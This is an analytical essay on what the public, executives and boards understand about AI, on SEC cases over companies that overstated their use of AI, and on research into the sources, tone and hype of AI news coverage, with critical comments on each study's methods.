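Suppose someone asks a chatbot for court cases to support an argument and receives five, each with a name, a date and a page number. Those details would be good evidence that the cases exist if the chatbot had copied them from a legal database, but they are much weaker evidence if a model composed the list from its weights, because a model can write a plausible page number for a case that never happened. This has caused trouble in real courts. Lin gives the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, a US lawsuit that exposed citations an AI had fabricated.

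People who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database thus have a reason to trust a fluent wrong answer. Mishra argues that this misconception may be at the root of many problems with AI misinformation. He introduces this inference with "It seems to me" and gives no figures comparing trust between people who chose the database and people who did not. Searchlight's dataset is public and the survey also covered attitudes, so an analyst could look for such a difference. Even a clear difference would not show whether the belief causes the trust or whether people who already trust chatbots assume that there must be a database behind them.

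People do accept wrong answers from AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the chosen questions. Participants who could consult it got 9% right, compared with 27% for people without AI. A cash incentive raised the AI group's score only to 16%. Participants may have accepted the wrong answers because they thought that the AI looks things up, that it is smarter than they are, or that checking was not worth the effort.

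Better evidence would come from an experiment that changed what people believe about how a chatbot produces its answers, then measured how often they accepted wrong ones. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment close to this, with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read a text that explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of text, described its limitations and gave tips for using it. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four of which were wrong.

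The students who had read the explanation accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group. With so few students, the result is compatible with the explanation having lowered acceptance by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13. The effect on correct solutions was clearer. Students who had read the explanation rejected 37% of them, compared with 19% in the other group. The explanation seems to have made students trust ChatGPT less without helping them tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

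The experiment provides little evidence about the database belief in particular. Puppart and Aru did not ask the students what they believed beforehand, and a reasoning puzzle is a poor test of whether people think a chatbot retrieves facts. A question about an obscure historical date would be a better test.

### Knowledge and willingness to rely on AI

Earlier research mostly linked knowledge of AI to more careful use of it. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". Familiarity may not have caused the difference, since the two groups may have differed in many other ways. In a 2023 study by Horowitz and Kahn, people with more background knowledge of AI tended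 to make fewer mistakes, both in following bad advice and in ignoring good advice.

Judging by Searchlight's regular users, people don't learn this from using AI, so several researchers have tried to teach it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop made students better at rewording their questions to an AI and judging its answers. The Estonian students had spent about four minutes on their text, which may explain some of the difference in results.

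A short lesson can also work if it is specific. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, ran a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched an animation lasting less than four minutes about what ChatGPT can and can't do, some looked at seven images with the same content, and a control group saw a government poster on healthy eating. Average scores afterwards were as follows:

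| | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk health questions (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk health questions (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The lessons made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT to interpret a blood test or recommend a treatment, but just as willing to ask it what gout is. This selective caution is more useful than the Estonian students' general suspicion. But the Australians had received examples of questions to try and questions to avoid, so they may have been repeating the advice without any new idea of how a chatbot works. The trial also measured only intentions, which people may not act on. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who said they trusted ChatGPT more, perhaps because they thought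 it was conscious, were no more likely to take its advice.

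## What executives and company boards understand about AI

The people in those experiments decided only for themselves whether to trust ChatGPT, but executives decide for a whole company, as do boards of directors when they approve budgets. Evidence about what these leaders know comes from tests with right and wrong answers and from their ratings of themselves and each other. Only the tests measure knowledge directly. Pegasystems, a software company, and Forrester, a research and advisory firm, each ran such a test in 2024.

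### Two tests from 2024

Pegasystems' press release *Gen AI Inspiring Greater Enterprise Adoption of Other AI Types, Says Research* (2024) describes a survey of more than 500 business decision makers in North America, Europe and Australia by the research firm Savanta. In the survey, 93% said they had a good understanding of AI and how it works, but 65% could not pick out an accurate definition of generative AI. At least 58% must therefore have claimed a good understanding of AI without being able to pick out the definition. Only 3% said they did not know what generative AI was.

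This may well be overconfidence, but Pega did not publish the definitions it counted as accurate or inaccurate. If a wrong option differed from the right one only by a technicality, a competent manager could have chosen it.

The survey also asked how long AI had been in general business use, and 80% of respondents said less than five years. Only 7% said ten years or more, which Pega considers correct because mainstream use goes back to the 1980s. The majority may have conflated AI with ChatGPT, since their answer fits ChatGPT but is badly wrong for AI as a whole. However, respondents who took "general business use" to mean use by a large share of businesses had good grounds for saying less than five years. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites research that put the share of US firms using AI at 3% in a 2019 survey, five years before Pega's.

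The trade press overstated the result. ITPro's headline, *C-suites don't really understand what generative AI is*, referred to the most senior executives, but Pega had described its respondents only as business decision makers, which can include managers several levels down. Pega wrote that poor understanding "could explain" why 61% of respondents had been through a failed AI project, while ITPro wrote that it "goes some way to explaining" the failures. Even Pega's weaker claim was a guess, because it gave no separate failure rates for people who knew the definition and people who did not.

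Forrester tested more specific beliefs. In Forrester's *Even GenAI-Trained Execs Are Confused About It (Our Survey Shows)*, most executives accepted three statements that Forrester counted as false:

| Statement about generative AI | Executives who believed it | Forrester's verdict in 2024 | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its models are good at looking up and validating facts | 82% | Wrong | Still wrong for a model alone, partly right for a chatbot that searches the web |
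| Its tools always give the same output for the same prompt | 70% | Wrong | Still wrong |
| Its models are good for complex mathematical problems | 84% | Wrong | Right |

About three quarters of these people were vice presidents or above, and 66% had the final say on AI in their organisation. Many were therefore choosing products based on these beliefs. For example, an insurer whose managers expect identical outputs may test a chatbot once on each question and assume that customers will get the same answers.

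The percentages probably overstate the confusion, though. All three published statements are false, so a habit of agreeing with any statement would inflate all three figures. The result also can't show that executives know less than the public, because agreeing with a single statement is much easier than choosing among four explanations, as Searchlight's respondents had to do. Forrester's first statement has the same ambiguity as Searchlight's database option, and Forrester itself mentioned that Bing Chat did look things up.

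### The mathematics answer that expired

Forrester wrote that generative models "never have been" good at complex mathematical problems, and that this was why many products sent mathematical questions to ordinary calculating software instead.

By late 2026 this was wrong, as the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. In early December djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, objecting to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark but agreeing that AI can now solve major ones.

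An executive who gave the answer considered wrong in 2024 and never changed it is now right, mostly by luck. Some of the 84% may have just assumed that computers are good at maths. People who learned the accepted answer in 2024 and have not checked it since are now out of date. An engineering director among them might rule out AI for a hard modelling problem that it could solve.

Forrester's explanation that a model generates probable continuations of a sequence has held up better than its conclusion, because later training made models good at mathematics without changing that mechanism.

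The correct answer to the statement about identical outputs also hasn't changed, because the statement concerns how the software picks words, not how able the model is. Pollsters who ask about ability need to recheck the answer key each time they run the survey, and publish the key's date with the score. A journalist who quotes the 84% today as evidence of ignorance would be repeating an error that understates what AI can do.

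### How directors and chief executives rate each other

More recent surveys of company leaders rely on ratings. In March 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. In BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), 30% of the board members rated their understanding of AI as ahead of most peers, 45% as level with them and 23% as behind, while 2% were uncertain.

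BCG put these figures under the heading "Boards Think They Know AI" and pointed out that 75% considered themselves level with their peers or ahead. But directors who weren't overconfident could give almost the same answers. If most directors know about the same amount, most will truthfully say they are level, and about as many will be ahead as behind. Here, the share who said they were ahead was 7 points larger than the share who said they were behind. Comparisons with peers also don't measure how much directors know, since a director can be ahead of a group that knows very little.

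The chief executives were more critical. Asked what they wished their boards would do differently, more than half said that boards need to better understand the gap between headline hype and reality. One blamed "fake business news in the media", and another complained of a "headline-driven understanding". Some chief executives therefore think bad journalism influences their boards, but the comments don't show how often it does, because BCG selected only a handful to print and didn't trace any director's belief to a story.

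Chief executives also have a personal stake when they judge the board, because it sets their targets. Those in this survey believed that 35% of their performance review depended on meeting goals for returns on AI, and an executive who thinks those goals are too high has a motive to call the board gullible. Directors wanted chief executives to be "more bullish" and to use more imagination. The survey didn't test either group's understanding of AI, so we can't tell from it whether directors expect too much or executives expect too little.

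BCG gives two conflicting figures for the share of chief executives who think their board overestimates what AI can replace. The figure is "more than one-third" in the text but 63% in a chart caption in the web version. A reporter could quote either, and so present this as the view of a minority or of a clear majority.

The other problem is BCG's claim that directors who are less sure of their AI knowledge are more likely to think their company is moving too slowly, which it calls "board FOMO", or fear of missing out. Its chart covers directors who are "uncertain of their AI knowledge". If these are the 2% who chose "uncertain", there are only five or six of them. In the chart, 40% of them think the pace is too slow, 40% think it is inconsistent and 20% think it is right, which is exactly how five people would divide if they split two, two and one.

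Deloitte, which also advises companies, asked for an absolute rating instead of a comparison. In *Governance of AI*, 66% of respondents in early 2025 said their board had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, down from 79% in mid-2024. Deloitte used "AI" to mean all forms of AI, including machine learning and computer vision, so this is the broadest of the ratings.

The 13-point fall is too large to be chance if both samples were random, but Deloitte doesn't describe them as random. It surveyed 468 people the first time and 695 the second, and the second group may have included more people from companies that were keen on AI. The wording also combines knowledge with experience, so a board that had recently tried out a chatbot could truthfully report more experience without understanding any better how it worked.

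### A better sample and a different question

All four firms would gain if readers decided that executives need help with AI. Pega sells software for what it calls "left-brain" AI, which makes predictions and decisions, and its release promotes the idea that generative AI leads companies to buy left-brain AI as well. Forrester ends its article by offering clients sessions with its analysts. BCG and Deloitte sell advice to the same leaders whose knowledge they find inadequate. Each firm also chose its own questions and headlines, though none of this makes the answers false.

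The samples are a more serious weakness. None of the four firms explains how it found its respondents, and Forrester doesn't report how many it had, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the 84%. Yotzov and colleagues warn about paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups such as senior executives, citing research in which as many as 80% of respondents in such surveys were impostors. The four firms don't report whether they paid respondents or verified their identities.

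Yotzov and colleagues, in a paper published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, conducted a much more careful survey. They received answers from almost 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026, using standing panels of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks run the first three panels, and a university runs the Australian one. Recruiters for the American and British panels telephone people to confirm their job and company, and neither panel pays its members. Sales and employment growth reported by these two panels has closely matched official statistics for ten years.

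The questions were about use and effects, not knowledge. Executives saw a list of AI technologies and marked the ones their business used:

| Technology | Share of firms using it |
|---|---|
| Any AI | 69% |
| Text generation with large language models | 41% |
| Data processing with machine learning | about 30% |
| Visual content creation | about 30% |
| Image processing with machine learning | 20% |
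| Robotics | 9% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3% |

The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and about as many said it had not affected productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. Before the March 2026 revision, an abstract of the paper by Yotzov and colleagues put the share reporting no effect at "over 80%", so news stories based on different versions may disagree without either reporter having made a mistake.

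The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American employees who answered the same questions expected it to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. These forecasts can't be checked until about 2029.

The survey collected its last answers in January 2026, before most of that year's models existed. Its finding of "no effect" describes what executives had noticed by then, and it is weak evidence about what the technology could do for a firm in December 2026. The survey also didn't count failed projects, so it can't confirm or refute the popular claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail.

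Estimates of the share of firms that use AI vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues found 78% in the United States, while a US Census Bureau survey found 18% at about the same time. One reason for the gap is that Yotzov and colleagues gave more weight to firms with more employees, which are more likely to use AI. Question wording and the choice of respondents probably explain some of the rest. The claim that "most American companies use AI" may therefore be false even if most people work at companies that do.

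### Do leaders equate AI with chatbots?

None of these surveys directly measures how many leaders equate AI with chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives about the effects of AI, but it doesn't directly measure this either. Pega's question about the age of business AI comes closest, but its answer key is doubtful.

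Some indirect evidence suggests that many leaders do not equate AI with generative AI. In the table above, 69% of firms used some kind of AI but only 41% used language models to generate text, so at least 28% had an executive who reported another kind of AI and no text generation. Some of those firms may use only image generators, which are still generative AI. But when the executives looked three years ahead, they most often expected their firms to use machine learning for data processing.

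Pega showed respondents ten statements, five about generative AI and five about AI that predicts and decides, and asked which ones matched their company's AI. About 55% chose at least as many from the second group as from the first. But both surveys showed leaders a list. A manager may recognise "predictive analytics" on a list and still think only of ChatGPT when a colleague proposes "an AI project".

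Surveys can add to the confusion about AI. In a survey of more than 2,100 US and UK workers, Pega defined "AI agents" so broadly that its examples included chatbots and analytics tools. A worker who had only asked a chatbot to reword an email could count as a user of agents.

### What the confusion can cost

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to predict how many strawberries each shop will sell next Tuesday. The usual tool is a forecasting model, which learns from past sales, prices, weather and holidays. The chain can test the model by holding back last month's sales data and comparing the model's predictions for that month with the actual sales. A manager who thinks AI means chatbots might instead buy a chatbot subscription and ask it for the number. The chatbot would give a number with sensible reasons about sunshine and school holidays, and the manager might judge the forecast by how convincing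 those reasons were.

The mistake is less clear-cut than it was in 2024, because a good agent in late 2026 could write a forecasting program, train it on the chain's records and test it. But the manager would have to give it those records and ask for a tested forecast, which requires knowing that forecasting is a different job from conversation. Otherwise the chain pays for both the subscription and the strawberries it throws away.

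Treating all AI as one technology can also stop a company from buying or using useful tools. A director who thinks that every kind of AI hallucinates may vote against fraud detection software. A company that bans "AI" from its accounts department may unintentionally ban its invoice scanner.

Don Schuerman, Pega's chief technology officer, blames the media for some of this. He told ITPro that journalists treat AI as a "very amorphous thing" when it is a collection of separate technologies, and that even a driverless car contains hundreds of AIs doing different jobs. He wants companies' technology chiefs to specify which kind they need for each task. This is good advice, though Pega sells one of the less famous kinds. How much money firms lose this way is unknown.

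### Companies that claimed AI they did not have

Buyers and investors who can't tell one kind of AI from another may also fail to notice when a product or company uses very little AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, calls false claims about the use of AI "AI washing".

The SEC brought its first cases over false claims about AI in March 2024, against two investment advisers. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed for four years that it fed clients' data into an AI that predicted which companies were "about to make it big", when it could not do this. It also found that Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted or denied the findings.

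Presto Automation sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and it told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, who entered every order by hand.

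Presto also reported that its system completed more than 95% of orders without "intervention", but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. In January 2023, one of its executives objected internally that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was slightly exaggerated, because the speech recognition was real. A later version still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders. The SEC (2025) imposed no civil penalty, citing Presto's cooperation and the steps it took to correct the problem. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

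A court has yet to decide the most serious case. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that the founder of Nate, a shopping app, raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human involvement, when contract workers typed in many of the orders. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges and put the true automation rate at "effectively zero percent", Fortune (2025) reported. According to the indictment, Fortune added, Nate also used bots for some transactions, so a story that described every purchase as manual would be wrong.

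Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In *The First Real Test* (2026), the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which defends companies in such investigations, called this the first AI-disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement. The news site The Information had reported in 2022, almost three years before the indictment, that Nate was using human labour in place of AI.

Some fraud cases against AI companies don't involve AI washing. In August 2026 the SEC settled with a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million for a marketplace for AI products. The complaint in *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) concerns unfounded revenue projections and a waiting list of customers that did not exist. It doesn't accuse the company of pretending to use AI.

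An SEC advisory committee made a nonbinding recommendation in December 2025 that companies define what they mean by "AI" when they report to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*.

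## What studies of AI news find about sources, tone and hype

Some chief executives in BCG's survey blamed the news for their boards' ideas about AI, but company leaders also supply much of that news. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, analysed eight months of AI stories in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about a new product, announcement or initiative from industry. A third of the sources cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

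The institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, adds that the products ranged from running shoes to sex robots, and that 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The release also changes one finding from a third of *sources* to a third of *articles*. These can be very different. If every article quotes one executive and two professors, a third of the sources come from industry, but all of the articles have an industry source.

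The counts show where stories began and who spoke in them, but not whether the stories were flattering, since an article about a new product can be harshly critical. Brennen and colleagues judged from their own reading that journalists often amplified companies' self-interested claims and rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem. Brennen pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting as part of the background. A general reporter with one afternoon to write about an AI product will probably reach the company's press office sooner than an independent engineer.

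Other early studies also found favourable coverage. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* reports that 78 of 90 newspaper articles on AI in health, most of them British, portrayed it as a hopeful development, and only four were negative.

Nielsen repeated this criticism in 2024, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cited a Canadian report that found "very few critical voices" in that country's established media, and a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and coauthors of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. Nielsen concluded that journalists often take claims about AI at face value, but acknowledged that these studies generally predate the boom in coverage of generative AI.

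Nielsen reports that computer scientists and people in the industry privately make the opposite complaint, that the coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Both sides are probably remembering real articles, but the articles an annoyed reader remembers are a poor sample of the coverage. David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, gave AI reporting about two out of ten because it treats AI as "a single entity". Counting sources or positive and negative stories would not detect this conflation.

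### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) gives more detailed evidence on sources. It analyzes 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whom it quoted and whether it stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks. The coders agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha generally above 0.80.

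| Articles | Number | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208 | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| Quoting only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| Quoting people with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Quoting nobody with a stake, or nobody at all | 41 | 12% | 71% | 17% |

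Vicsek and colleagues describe the coverage as cautious because the newspapers mostly wrote about everyday uses of AI and seldom made grand claims for it, although more articles stressed benefits than costs. The lead for benefits depends on the Journal, which supplied nearly half the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would be ahead by only about 42% to 40%.

Four in five of the 208 articles quoted at least one person with a stake in the product under discussion, while only 35 quoted a politician or government official and eight quoted an activist. Vicsek and colleagues counted not only company employees as having a stake but also university researchers who were building the system, because such researchers tend to be enthusiastic about their own work and may be looking for funding. A reporter who quotes a company's academic partner to balance the company's claims is therefore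 still not quoting an independent source.

The gap between 71% and 12% doesn't prove that the choice of sources changed the tone, because the subject of a story may determine both. A reporter covering a new voice assistant will naturally call the company that made it, whereas a columnist worried about police surveillance may quote nobody. The newspaper matters too. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% of those in the Journal. On a close reading, the reporters had supplied the criticism in such articles themselves. A comparison of stories about the same product on the same day that differed only in whom they quoted would be more convincing.

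Most of the articles contained neither hype nor what Vicsek and colleagues call disappointment rhetoric, statements that AI has fallen short of earlier promises. Disappointment was more common than hype. Grand claims usually took up a sentence or two and were tied to industry figures with a stake in the product, while some articles were about disappointment from the headline on. In all, 53% of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, but only five mentioned mass job losses and few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

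The Journal, which had the most favourable coverage, also published some of the sharpest attacks on hype. On June 29, 2022, it reported researchers saying "it is now time to reset expectations" after years of corporate promises. ChatGPT came out five months later. The Journal may have described the products of June 2022 accurately, but readers who lowered their expectations would have been badly prepared for the next four years, in which AI went from clumsy chatbots to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that djbinder recounts. Some articles in the sample made the responsible-sounding but wrong forecast that AI would progress gradually instead of bringing a revolution.

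The newspapers were more hopeful when they looked ahead. About 41% of the articles compared AI's present with its future, and the great majority of these predicted improvement. Of the articles that dealt only with the present, 48% stressed drawbacks and 39% stressed benefits. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that repeated coverage of AI's current faults can lead readers to assume the faults will last, even if no journalist predicts this.

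### Different verdicts from other countries

João Magalhães and Rik Smit, of the universities of Manchester and Groningen, also doubt that journalists have mainly hyped AI. They studied the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the release of ChatGPT. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the coverage showed fascination with the technology, but also repeatedly showed governments, companies, experts and citizens fighting over it. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change.

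Magalhães and Smit call the underlying message "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that AI is certain to change society but nobody knows how. Magalhães argues that this message served the interests of big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies deploy AI. This criticism is about whose politics the newspapers reflected, and a reader who thinks AI's spread really was close to inevitable could reject it while accepting every finding in the study.

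In *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, Ranieri judged Folha much more harshly. Ranieri studied 104 articles from Folha and its rival O Globo and concluded that Brazilian coverage was superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion. The two studies can both be right, because a newspaper can write constantly about power struggles over AI and still quote very few people.

Findings about which AI dangers journalists report depend just as much on the researchers' categories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to find the harms described in articles from six countries, then sorted them with an existing list of AI risks. The most common category was "Socioeconomic & Environmental". Their second paper that year, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered 27 countries and separated societal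 from environmental risks. Societal risks were the most common and environmental risks the least common, just behind existential ones. A journalist could therefore cite these two papers for opposite claims about how much the press worries about AI's effect on the environment.

In the six-country study, right-leaning American outlets most often covered misuse of AI by malicious people, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on socioeconomic and environmental issues. But the sample included only the articles that the researchers' software could download, about 17.5% of those on their list. Paywalls blocked many of the others, so the study provides little evidence about newspapers that charge for most of their articles, such as the Wall Street Journal.

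### Is North American coverage unusually cautious?

A 12-country comparison by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) found North American AI news relatively negative, according to Piper and Pearman's summary in *The Many Morals of AI* (2026). Piper and Pearman asked whether the North American press is worried about AI in particular or gloomy about most things.

Piper and Pearman searched 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and got 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024. They used a language model to list each article's three central topics, and kept the 8,924 articles in which AI was one of them. For comparison, they drew 1,000 articles per region at random from the rest. Their abstract describes all 12,924 as news articles "about AI", although AI was not a central topic in the 4,000 comparison articles.

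Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then wrote a one-sentence moral for each story, reduced it to at most three keywords, and labelled the article positive, neutral or negative. If a story reported that a hospital had sent patients' records to a software company without asking the patients, the moral might be that institutions must protect the people whose data they hold, and the keywords might be "privacy" and "responsibility". Both are among the 13 words that Piper and Pearman counted as signs of caution.

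Piper and Pearman found that North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to contain at least one caution keyword. The gap fell to 5.0 points when they compared stories with the same label (positive, neutral or negative), and this smaller gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out one newspaper at a time. In North America, 33.1% of AI stories were negative, compared with 40.8% of comparison articles. In the other regions, the figures were 12.8% to 14.7% for AI stories and 14.9% to 24.5% for comparison articles. Piper and Pearman concluded that most of the extra caution is part of a general negativity in North American news.

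That may be true, but the adjustment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Piper and Pearman asked the models whether a story represented *AI* positively, negatively or neutrally, and did not ask about the story's general mood (the instructions are in an appendix). A story that warns about AI will usually represent AI negatively, so adjusting for that label removes much of the caution that the adjustment was meant to explain. Similarly, comparing only restaurant reviews with the same star rating could hide a difference in how much Parisians and Londoners complain about the food.

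The comparison articles have a related problem. They all came up in the search for AI, some because they mentioned it in passing and others by accident, such as stories about Air India. It is unclear how a model judged the portrayal of AI in an article about an airline. It may have rated the article's general mood instead, in which case the 40.8% does describe how gloomy the comparison articles were. Even then, articles that contain the letters "AI" are not a random sample of the news. A better test would randomly sample articles from the same newspapers, regardless of subject, and ask about their mood without mentioning AI.

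Switching the language model from Gemini to GPT-4o also cut the odds that a story received a caution keyword roughly in half, about as much as switching from a North American newspaper to one in China. Piper and Pearman accounted for this, and the remaining regional gap appeared with both models. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly reliable, but the share of stories labeled "cautious" is not, because it depends on which model was used. Some of the keywords are also ambiguous. "Trust" and "security" both count as caution, though a story about two companies building trust as partners contains no warning.

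There is no reason to treat the other regions' average as neutral, although the paper's subtitle suggests this by referring to a "cautionary bias" in North American news. The Chinese state, which promotes the country's AI industry, owns China Daily, one of the two outlets in the Chinese group. North American newspapers could be too cautious, the others could be too enthusiastic, or both. Finding out would require checking whether the articles' warnings and promises were accurate.

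### What counts as hype

Vicsek and colleagues concluded that AI was not in a hype phase in 2021–22. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) found "significant hype" in established news outlets around ChatGPT's arrival. The sharp rise in AI coverage in 2023 explains some of the difference, but the two studies would probably have reached different conclusions even about the same articles.

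Studies of AI news differ on what counts as hype. For Vicsek and colleagues, hype requires both extremely positive language and growing media attention. They found little such language in the year they studied. Whether attention was growing depends on the starting point, since there was less AI coverage than in 2019 but far more than in the early 2010s. In *Generative AI Adoption*, the signs of hype include emotional appeals to the technology's superiority and the message that its spread is inevitable. Magalhães and Smit found the same message of inevitability in three newspapers but presented it as an alternative to hype.

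Other definitions of hype depend little on what an article says. *The Hype Index* (2025) measures how much news attention a listed company gets, with one version adjusted for the company's size, so a company could score high because its factory burned down. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that news articles, advertisements and social media posts create hype by generating attention, anticipation and urgency. It rejects the idea that hype is merely a distortion of a neutral description. Under this definition, exaggeration helps create hype, but an entirely accurate front-page story could presumably create it too.

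| Study | What counts as hype | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Extremely positive claims together with growing coverage | No hype phase in three US newspapers in 2021–22 |
| *Generative AI Adoption* | Emotional appeals to AI's superiority and claims that its spread is inevitable | Significant hype around ChatGPT's launch |
| Magalhães and Smit | Treated as separate from claims of inevitability | Less hype than critics assume |
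| *The Hype Index* | Amount of news attention | Varies by company and over time |
| *Strategic Polysemy* | Whatever generates attention, anticipation and urgency | News coverage helps to create it |

Researchers also disagree about whether hype has to be positive. Vicsek and colleagues left out "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with predictions of catastrophe, because the newspapers they studied printed so little of it, but they say future studies should include it. Including it could change a newspaper's classification from "cautious" to "hyping" even if its coverage stayed the same.

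In ordinary speech, to hype something is to promise more than the evidence supports. This is the only one of these meanings that makes hype a kind of inaccuracy, and none of the studies in the table tested for it, because that would have required looking up the evidence. It is also harder to apply than it sounds, because a critic can be right to call a prediction unsupported but wrong to call it false. Suppose a columnist had written in June 2022 that AI would solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics within five years. Little evidence at the time supported such a confident prediction, so it would have been hype, but it would also have come true.

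### Recent papers about old news

Academic papers on AI news come out long after the news itself. In an abstract published in January 2026, Vicsek and colleagues write in the present tense that coverage "tends to adopt a cautious tone", and they give no dates. The newest article they studied was by then three and a half years old and had appeared before ChatGPT. Piper and Pearman's paper came out in October 2026, two years after the last article in their study. A reporter who read only the abstracts could easily take both as descriptions of the press today.

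Studies with newer samples are less thorough. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines up to July 2025, but not the article text, where a reporter might quote a critic. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes an analysis by Carma, a company that sells media analysis, of 12,000 articles from 2025. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined English-language coverage of generative AI up to 2023.

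| Study | Sample | Dates of the articles | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | Global English-language news on generative AI | 2018–2023 | Optimistic overall, more reserved on regulation and security |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three US newspapers | July 2021–June 2022 | 46% mostly benefits, 37% mostly costs |
| Piper and Pearman | 2,832 North American AI articles | January 2022–September 2024 | 33% negative |
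| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024–July 2025 | Mostly neutral to positive |
| Carma | 12,000 articles from 500 outlets worldwide | January–December 2025 | 57% positive |

The rows can't be read as a trend, because the countries, the outlets and the meaning of "positive" differ between them. The table does make it hard to believe that AI news has been overwhelmingly hostile, at least until the end of 2025. Carma also found that chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive group of commentators, much as Brennen and colleagues had found in Britain seven years earlier.

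None of these samples includes an article from 2026, so they miss the wave of mathematical proofs, the coding agents that programmers came to rely on, and the public disputes of September. These studies therefore can't show whether journalists are currently hyping AI or playing it down.

### Tone is not accuracy

Researchers who count sources or positive and negative stories have not checked whether the stories are true. Nielsen's complaint that journalists take claims "at face value" is about how carefully they check them, and unchecked claims can still be correct.

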